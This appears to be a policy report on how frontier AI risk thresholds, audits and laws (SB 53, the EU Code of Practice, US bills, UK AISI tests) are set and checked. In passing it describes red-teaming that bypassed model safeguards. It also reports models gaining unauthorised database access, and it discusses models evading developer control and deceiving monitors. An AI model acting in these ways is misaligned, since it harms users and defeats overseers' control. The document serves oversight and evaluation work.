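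Suppose society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack and expects 100 attempts a year. When the probabilities are this small, the yearly chance is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. Each attempt may therefore succeed at most one time in a million:

1/10,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000

If an attempt without AI succeeds one time in 2 million, a model may at most double the chance. The result changes quickly with the number of attempts:

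| Attempts a year | Highest tolerable chance per attempt | Chance per attempt without AI | What a model may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2 million | At most quadruple it |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | At most double it |
| 200 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | Not raise it at all |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | Not raise it at all; the risk is already five times the limit |

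Even a perfect test could show only that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, not whether that increase is tolerable. That depends on how many people will try, which nobody can learn by testing a model. The model may also change how many people try. If it doubles both the chance of success and the number of people who try, the yearly risk rises to 1 in 5,000, twice what society tolerates.

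The last row seems unfair to developers, since the risk was too high before they built anything. Koessler and colleagues suggest that where a danger existed before AI, the limit should usually apply to the risk that AI adds. Suppose society allowed AI to add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of harm. With 100 attempts a year, a model could raise each attempt's chance of success by 20%, and with 1,000 attempts by 2%. The limit becomes stricter as attempts increase but never falls to zero. Koessler and colleagues want the limit stated as an absolute amount because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

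### When the inputs are guesses

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the numbers in such a calculation. Anterola and colleagues largely agree when it comes to biological attacks. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that their observed rate is effectively zero, nobody has seen the full chain of stages succeed, and any casualty figure is hypothetical. Experts can give careful estimates, but there is no record of attacks to check them against.

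In the invented example, an analyst who expects 50 attempts would let a model quadruple the chance of success, and one who expects 200 would allow no increase. If the number of attempts and the chance of success without AI could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the permitted increase could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A limit such as "at most double" therefore reflects the analyst's assumptions more than any measurement.

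Developers' thresholds depend on similar assumptions, though they rarely state them. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic tested how much its models helped experts write biological protocols, and set its warning level at a doubling of the score. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. A better protocol does not necessarily lead to a successful attack, but anyone reassured by a factor below 2 is still assuming something about how many people will attempt an attack and how often they would succeed without the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too imprecise for consistent enforcement. Such phrases also leave the assumption entirely unstated, whereas an explicit calculation lets critics identify which number is wrong.

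Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do, while governments hold intelligence about would-be attackers. Neither can therefore estimate the risk well alone. Analysts can update their estimates as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many events so that new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others.

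Rough guesses may sometimes be good enough. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Their reference level, loosely based on US state laws, was $1 billion. Most of the increase came from phishing and other common crimes, which defenders can also use AI to fight. Without any of those crimes, the increase would still be about $18 billion. If they had also started from the lowest plausible cost of cybercrime, $100 billion, the increase would be less than $4 billion, which is still above the reference level.

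The result therefore holds even with large errors in two of the inputs. But the paper also uses its own figures for how much AI increases each type of attack, and those could be wrong too. Its result for models that only vetted customers can use is much less certain, because it is closer to the limit and depends on untested guesses about how well the vetting works.

The objection is a strong reason not to base release decisions automatically on a calculated number, but a weaker reason to let developers set the tolerable level of harm, since they have to guess too. To account for the uncertainty, Raman and colleagues propose a margin of safety and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds. For models that anyone can download, for example, they suggest a limit halfway to the ability of a human expert.

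A company might also exploit the uncertainty to produce conveniently low estimates. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check these estimates or require separate assessors for each stage of an attack.

### Proposals for common limits

Raman and colleagues proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk in 2025. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum limits for three areas. Companies could set stricter limits for themselves.

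| Area | Raman and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A model is substantially more useful than sources such as the internet, scientific papers and manuals | A preset rise in an attacker's chance of success, such as a doubling, mainly at the hardest stages; not yet usable |
| Cyberattacks | A model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, among other criteria | A model completes the whole 32-step attack on the simulated network |
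| AI research | A model substantially accelerates AI research and development, among other criteria | A model makes AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months |

The cyberattack limit is the easiest to test. It specifies the task, a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed harness, and requires evaluators to choose the number of attempts in advance. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the authors think a line between no successes and some is easier to defend than one at, say, 5%.

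The rule has a statistical flaw, though. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the verdict, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success always meets that condition with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring two or three successes would fix this.

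The paper could not set a usable limit for biological weapons because it found no test that covers the whole attack, has been validated by several companies and still leaves models room to improve. According to the paper, experts would first need to estimate how much AI helps at the hardest stages.

Outside definitions aren't always very independent or precise. Anterola and colleagues derived the limit for AI research from thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, looking for a level that all three implicitly accept. This makes agreement more likely, but it does not show that the level is safe. Raman and colleagues also drew on company frameworks for their biological threshold, and they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable.

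One independent list of harms is broader than most developers' lists. It includes discrimination, illegal content and the loss of so many jobs that large groups fall into poverty. An evaluator who tested only against developers' thresholds would miss most of these.

### Who should set the limits and build the tests

Most of these proposals divide the work among several groups. Raman and colleagues want researchers and civil society to study how severe the harms would be, governments to decide what is acceptable, and developers to show that their models stay within the limits. *Bounding the Black Box* would start with the public process and then have standards bodies such as ISO turn the agreed failure rates into technical standards. Ziosi and colleagues note proposals for panels that include the public, especially for harms such as discrimination that a capability test may miss.

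*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get tests built. A government institute can develop an evaluation itself, develop it with hired experts, pay outside groups to work independently, or leave it to AI companies. Government institutes can use classified information and have no product to sell, but the work is expensive for them. Companies have the expertise and the models, but they also have a conflict of interest. Outside groups can experiment more freely, but a government has less control over the quality of their tests.

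Thurnherr and colleagues propose choosing who builds a test in two steps. The first is to identify who has the necessary skills, money, model access and security clearances. The second is to choose the most suitable of those candidates. Speed and independence both matter in that choice, and speed matters especially if the danger is near. If a candidate stands to gain from a favourable result, the government should ask whether it could detect a faulty test and how long that would take.

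They apply these steps to three examples:

- **Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons.** The test may need classified information and deep access to the model, so a government institute should build it.
- **Help with biological weapons from unclassified information.** An uplift study requires biological expertise but little special access. Governments should pay several outside groups to develop tests, and might also require companies to develop some that others can verify.
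- **Help with cyberattacks.** Evaluators can test this through ordinary access to the model, and many experts work outside government. The recommendation is the same as for the uplift study.

These rules are about building tests, but they also affect the criterion. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that developing an evaluation can include writing the threat scenario and deciding how to judge the results. A company that builds the test for a public limit could still influence what the limit means in practice.

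### Mandates and disagreement

Evaluation firms and university laboratories have no electoral mandate to decide how many deaths are tolerable. An evaluator that sets its own limit and declares a model unsafe is making a political judgement, even if its tests are excellent.

The same objection applies to developers, who make such judgements whenever they release a model, usually without stating them. An evaluator can avoid setting the limit itself by applying one from a public body, or by reporting its estimate and showing which limits the model would breach. In the invented example, a model that raised an attacker's chances by 50% would be acceptable if society expected 100 attempts a year and unacceptable if it expected 200. An evaluator could report both results and leave the choice to a government. This answers the objection only if a government then chooses, and few have set limits precise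 enough to use. Until they do, an evaluator's own limit is best treated as a proposal.

Experts also disagree about both the facts and what matters. Koessler and colleagues would consider limiting developers' responsibility to large-scale harm from single events, especially where no other company could be held to account. Raman and colleagues want to include slow, cumulative harms such as discrimination and unemployment. Official limits vary even for a single type of harm. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the tolerable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

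Setting a limit on risk depends partly on value judgments that more data would not settle. The Dutch nuclear limit requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. A regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely. The difference reflects a view that one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, and experts have no special authority to make that judgment for everyone else.

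Regulators in other industries have set limits despite such disagreements, sometimes after consulting the public, as the US nuclear regulator did. Koessler and colleagues see the difficulty as a reason to start the discussion early. But if countries' limits for AI differed as much as their limits for industrial accidents, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another, and there would be no single definition for all developers.

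## The case for combining the two, and how laws do it

An evaluator who checks a developer only against its own thresholds can clear one whose thresholds are too weak, while an evaluator who checks only against an outside limit can clear a developer that has broken its own commitments.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for doing both. In their frontier AI audit, the auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The auditor also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on access to information the developer doesn't publish.

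The model is financial auditing, in which accountants check particular figures in a company's statements and examine the internal controls behind them. Brundage and colleagues also cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and too much depended on Boeing certifying its own work.

Under one proposal, private organisations would carry out the audits, because most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. This division would also prevent any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

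### What auditors would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as ones with self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. Brundage and colleagues left out slower changes to society, including the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI, whereas Raman and colleagues' independent definitions include mass unemployment.

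Auditors would study the whole company, because they can learn little about the rest from one safe product. A developer may control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. It may also add a tool or relax a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when software links a model to other tools and lets it work for hours. Good safeguards on the public service are also of little use if a thief can copy the model.

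Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes "abstraction errors". To avoid them, auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as AI systems. They can use records of computing use to find a training run that the company hasn't disclosed, and interviews and decision logs to check whether staff follow the written rules. An evaluator who tested only a newly announced model against the developer's threshold could miss both the undisclosed run and any failure to follow the rules.

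If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. Auditors would also list the conditions their conclusions depend on, such as the model version, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough and very uncertain costs:

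| Level | Duration | Examples of access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
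| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, process and decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 would be strict enough to verify an agreement between rival countries such as the United States and China.

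Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become possible in the first half of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with heavy investment.

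The levels measure how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how demanding the criterion is. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had kept a promise too weak to protect anyone. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the quality of the outside standards.

### Where the outside standards would come from

Auditors would record their criteria before the work began, which would make it harder for anyone to adjust them once the results were known. They could draw on regulations, international standards, industry best practice and the company's own commitments, and experts would write further criteria where none of these gave enough guidance.

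Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for frontier AI is universally accepted, and that the existing ones aren't detailed enough. An auditor could start verifying a company's claims now, but would have much less guidance for judging whether its practices were good enough.

Two of the four sources also come largely from the developers. Companies write their own commitments, and much of the industry's best practice comes from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An auditor who relied on these sources would be comparing one company with its competitors, which could expose an unusually careless developer but not carelessness across the whole industry. Regulation is the source least open to this problem, provided lawmakers write the limits themselves.

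### California's SB 53

On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. The governor had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, the year before.

SB 53 contains an independent harm definition. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the wording of "catastrophic risk". It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes:

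- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model behaves in one of several listed ways. These include giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human intervention, and evading the control of its developer or user. Under the Assembly's text, a model that escaped its developer's control without putting lives or property at risk on this scale would not meet the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the behaviours alongside the casualty figure, as if each were a catastrophic risk by itself.

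The company decides how to recognise such a risk. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, a large developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework that describes how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The framework must also explain the company's thresholds, but the statute doesn't supply any. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

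Brookings, a think tank, estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. They had mostly made voluntary commitments before, and now face penalties for breaking them. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. They can also be penalised for failing to publish required documents or report serious incidents.

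According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, once enough AI auditors were available. These would have been compliance reviews, checking whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The same version set the casualty figure at more than 100 people. The final law halved that figure and does not require audits, although developers must describe their use of outside assessors.

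### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but California is still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises the state on questions such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

Their argument starts from what they call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose their reasons, while public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules.

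On this view, checking companies' claims comes before setting outside limits and makes those limits better informed. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes mandatory transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument is persuasive for hazards that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as a model's help with the later stages of a biological attack. It is weaker where evaluators already have a usable test. An outside limit on cyberattacks, for example, wouldn't have to wait for years of company reports. Companies also choose the tests and write the summaries, so they can shape the evidence to suit themselves. A regulator might learn a lot about how often developers stayed below their own thresholds but very little about whether those thresholds were safe.

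Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, obtain enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research. They note that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so waiting already carries real risks.

### The EU's Code of Practice

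The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

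Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out that chapter. It names four risks that need particular attention, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Companies must develop scenarios for how each risk could cause harm in the real world. They must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights.

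Commitment 4 lets companies set their own thresholds. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to set their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", judge each model against them, and then decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using it. The detailed measures limit this discretion somewhat. For the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and justify its use of these tiers.

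The Code goes further than SB 53 on outside testing. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test models, with two exceptions that the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. A company may skip the outside evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Even when outside evaluation is required, the company makes the decision under Commitment 4.

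The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code, which is only one way to show compliance with the Act.

The two regimes divide the five choices in an evaluation as follows:

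| Choice | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Statute | Code names four risks; company looks for others |
| Threat scenario | Company, within the behaviours listed in the statute | Company |
| Threshold | Company | Company, which must justify it |
| Test | Company, which describes how it uses outsiders | Company and external evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Verdict | Company; the attorney general can sue if it breaks its framework | Company; the Commission can enforce the Act |

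Both regimes use harms defined outside the developer and thresholds set by the developer. Neither does what Brundage and colleagues propose, because neither gives auditors a numerical limit, set by a public body, to compare results with. Brundage and colleagues found that the Code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, while California's and New York's laws cover them only partly. The Code also partly covers harms such as emotional dependence, which the two state laws leave out.

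### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in late 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two, according to KPMG (2026). All three aim to reduce catastrophic risks from large frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such a requirement makes developers' thresholds more important in law but does not make them stricter.

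The three states may set the rules for the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their models are used. But KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state laws.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Institute for Law and AI called the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI. In July they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors wanted independent audits and national standards that would avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

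By 4 December the debate had moved towards stronger government powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

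| Proposal | Who would test models | Who would set the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Probably developers for routine checks, since there would be no binding federal safety standards; the government when it blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, which would have to approve a model before release |
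| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators embedded in companies | The government, through mandatory safety standards |

The middle entry in the last column is an inference from the approval power. A regulator that must approve every release needs some idea of what is acceptable, whether or not it publishes a number.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the combined approach. It would make safety frameworks mandatory and add federal requirements with civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Developers would still make promises, but they would have to do more than keep them. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, put more weight on verification, saying that companies should show they had "done their homework" and that outsiders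 should check it.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require developers to "specify" and "adhere to bounds" on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This wording could let a company propose its own limit, which would be independent only if the regulator rejected lenient proposals. Most of the measures would come into effect after 18 months, though the government would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

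### Does a legal definition of harm constrain a company's threshold?

California's definition specifies how large a harm must be but not how likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that one developer sets its threshold at a model that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing more than 50 people by 1 in 100,000, and another sets its threshold at 1 in 1,000. Both thresholds use the statute's harm, but the second developer tolerates 100 times as much added risk.

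Suppose an evaluator estimates that each company's latest model adds 1 in 10,000. The cautious developer has crossed its threshold and could face a penalty if it releases the model without the safeguards it promised. Its rival is at a tenth of its own threshold, so it can release an equally dangerous model without breaking its framework. A law that penalises broken promises therefore gives both developers a reason to promise less.

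The words "foreseeable and material" offer some protection. A court might decide that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is clearly material, in which case the developer couldn't ignore the risk. But the phrase only determines which risks a framework has to address and doesn't limit how much of each risk the developer may accept.

The "single incident" condition leaves another gap. If criminals used a model to extort $150,000 from each of 10,000 small companies, the total damage would be $1.5 billion, but it would not count unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without ever setting a threshold for the small-company attacks that the outside body in the earlier example wanted to limit. Anterola and colleagues, by contrast, compared a $1 billion reference level with the total that a model would add to cybercrime in a year.

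Defenders of SB 53 can reply that even a loose definition limits what a company may leave out. A developer's framework can't ignore biological weapons, for example. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that chose an unreasonably high threshold and then assured the public that its model was safe might therefore violate the law even if it had followed its framework.

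These constraints mostly affect honesty and coverage. The EU Code does more to constrain the threshold itself, because a company must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. How much this matters will depend on whether the Commission is willing to reject a bad explanation. A public limit on the chance of harm would constrain both developers in the example directly, but such limits are hard to write because they rely on uncertain estimates.

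### Can a company choose the verdict it prefers?

An evaluator who applies two criteria will sometimes get conflicting results. In the hypothetical intrusion example, the model passed the developer's threshold but failed the outside body's limit. The company could announce that it had "passed an independent evaluation" and mention the failure only in the appendix. A single criterion would give it fewer ways to present a failure as a success.

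The simplest remedy is to make the outside limit a minimum, so that a developer must meet it as well as any stricter promise of its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two checks each wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time and that their errors are unrelated. The model would get through 4% of the time if it had to pass both checks, compared with 36% if passing either were enough.

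Requiring models to pass both checks also means that more safe models fail. If each check wrongly fails 5% of safe models and the errors are independent, almost 10% of safe models would fail at least one. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, because evaluators would have the same access and often use the same tests for both checks. The extra protection and the number of extra failures would then both be smaller than in the example.

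Clear reporting can help where no law makes the outside limit binding. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to describe its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. An auditor who had named both the developer's threshold and the outside limit as criteria in advance would then have to report on both. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, but the public might see only a summary or a redacted version, and a company could still quote only the favourable finding.

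A law's penalties matter more than its wording. Under SB 53, a developer that stayed within its own framework but exceeded an outside evaluator's limit would not break the law merely by doing so. Because the two results would carry different legal weight, the company would have good reason to emphasise its own. The SAFE AI Act would change this by making federal standards binding, but the White House accord would not, because it is voluntary.

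Doing both also costs more, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If all five to eight companies in Brookings' estimate had an AAL-2 audit at the minimum price, the total would be $5 million to $8 million. Qualified people are harder to find. Brundage and colleagues propose combining specialists from several organisations, since few evaluators employ experts in all of AI, biology, security and corporate governance. The EU's exception for companies that can't appoint a suitable evaluator is a sensible response to this shortage, but a developer that uses it runs its own tests against its own criteria.

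## What government institutes test, and by whose criteria

Governments have published few of the independent limits that evaluators lack, though their institutes seem well placed to set them. The institutes have no model to sell, and they can draw on intelligence about attackers that companies may never see. The UK's institute has mostly measured what models can do without saying what level of capability would be unacceptable. The US government has written a criterion but keeps it secret. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model, but the EU's Code of Practice leaves most thresholds to the companies.

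### How UK AISI chooses its tests

UK AISI began work in November 2023 inside the UK's science and technology department. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* listed testing advanced models before and after release as the first of its three functions. AISI has no rules of its own to enforce, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented the institute's research as a way to inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation.

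The institute picks its own subjects. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists four:

- misuse of models for chemical, biological and cyber attacks
- effects on people and society, such as manipulation and unsafe advice
- AI agents that act in ways that limit human oversight
- the strength of developers' safeguards

Staff looked for the risks that could cause the most harm, and preferred those where the government had special expertise and other groups weren't already doing the work. The resulting list overlaps with developers' frameworks on weapons and hacking but covers a wider range of everyday harms.

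For each risk, staff write threat scenarios, which they call pathways to harm, and design tests around them. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like one, and staff may copy them from recorded conversations with such users. A low score in one kind of hacking doesn't mean a model will score low in the others, because the institute found that performance varies greatly between them. When a harm is too dangerous to test directly, staff use a harmless substitute and have to show, with help from specialists, that it resembles the real thing.

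The tests range from automatically marked questions to uplift studies with human volunteers. In between is red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of a model. They may work through the known steps of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. Because this takes so much labour, experts usually try each scenario only once. In 2024 the institute was piloting three tiers of testing to decide where to spend that effort:

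| Tier | Work | When the institute uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests in many areas | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Custom attempts to draw out a model's abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some red teaming | When tier 1 suggests a relevant increase over the previous best models | One to two weeks |
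| 3, elevated | Full red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | After a large jump in capability or worrying results in tier 2 | Several weeks |

A model moves up a tier mainly because it does better than earlier models, and the consequence is more testing. This criterion is neither a developer's threshold nor a definition of intolerable harm. It makes sense for a small staff with tight deadlines, but it has the weakness that Ziosi and colleagues called the "boiling frog" effect, since a series of modest improvements might never look like a jump.

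### From a hacking scenario to a reported number

UK AISI's hacking tests from May 2024 are a simple example of how an institute turns a scenario into a score. The concern was that a model's coding skills could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The institute used capture-the-flag challenges rather than attacks on real networks. In these hacking puzzles, the solver must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The flag is the same every time, so a computer can mark the result.

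According to AISI (2024), each model could run code, type commands and edit files. For the harder puzzles, the models also had the specialist software that human competitors use. Staff counted the puzzles each model solved. The most capable models solved more than half of the puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students.

The comparison with students gives readers a rough idea of how hard the puzzles are, but the result doesn't establish whether the performance is dangerous. Breaking into a power station is much harder than solving half the puzzles in a school competition, and the institute would have needed a further argument to say what share of solved puzzles should cause alarm.

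The tests have since become much harder. UK AISI now also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent works through many steps without help. The 32-step attack that GPT-5.5 completed twice and Mythos Preview six times took place on one of these ranges. UK AISI called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking and the second to finish one of its simulations.

With ten attempts each, the 95% intervals for the success rate run from about 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5 and from 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview. The intervals overlap, so these runs alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at hacking. They are much stronger evidence that both models can do something earlier models couldn't.

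The thresholds came from outside the institute. OpenAI applied its own framework to GPT-5.5, and Anterola and colleagues based their proposed common limit on the 32-step attack. The same government test can therefore be used with a developer's thresholds or with independently defined ones, as long as the institute describes the test clearly enough for others to use.

### Human experts and older models as yardsticks

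Most of the institute's published figures compare models with people or with older models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The length of the tasks that models could finish unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months, and in May 2026 the institute reported that it was doubling faster. In chemistry and biology, models first matched the institute's PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%.

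These measures don't depend on any company's framework, and they clearly show the trend in models' abilities. But an expert's score doesn't mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous, since a model that answers questions better than biologists may still give poor guidance in the laboratory. The institute has also found that models increasingly give useful help during laboratory work, which is more direct evidence about the danger.

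The UK and US institutes used similar comparisons in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that, with suitable software, the Anthropic model matched and sometimes outdid human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available tricks defeated its safeguards in most cases, and UK AISI noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other systems. The institutes also compared o1 with other models in hacking, reasoning and biology. Such comparisons can show that one model is better at biology than another, but deciding whether either should be on sale requires a threshold from another source.

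Safeguard tests come closer to using a developer's criteria. When UK AISI bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided, and success meant getting the model to produce content that OpenAI prohibits. The institute regards checking companies' claims as part of its job, so it can use a company's criteria in some tests and its own in others.

The UK institute makes modest claims for its results. In 2024 it considered the science "too nascent" to certify that a model is safe, so a company can't fairly present a UK test as official approval. The institute also publishes only part of its work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed published evaluations, although the institute had tested 22 models whose names it withheld. It had made 1.8 million attempts to get past their safeguards, recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours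 and found every model vulnerable. These totals are good evidence about the industry, but without the models' names they are of little help to someone choosing between products.

In October 2024 the institute described clearly defined risk and capability thresholds as part of a "gold standard" for release decisions. It thought governments should have a significant role in setting them, and had begun to identify some itself. It wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide beforehand which scores would count as crossing it. Two years later, the institute still mostly ranks models and describes trends in its announcements.

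*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI. The first is the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks", and the second is the lack of legal powers to get access to models. The two may be connected, because an institute that can't demand access to models has a reason to avoid announcing that one has failed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI relies on companies' goodwill for early access, which was already under threat.

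### The October 2026 call for best practice

UK AISI is now trying to influence how companies work, without setting limits for them. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister promised progress towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices the institute considers most urgent. It argues that capabilities have outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

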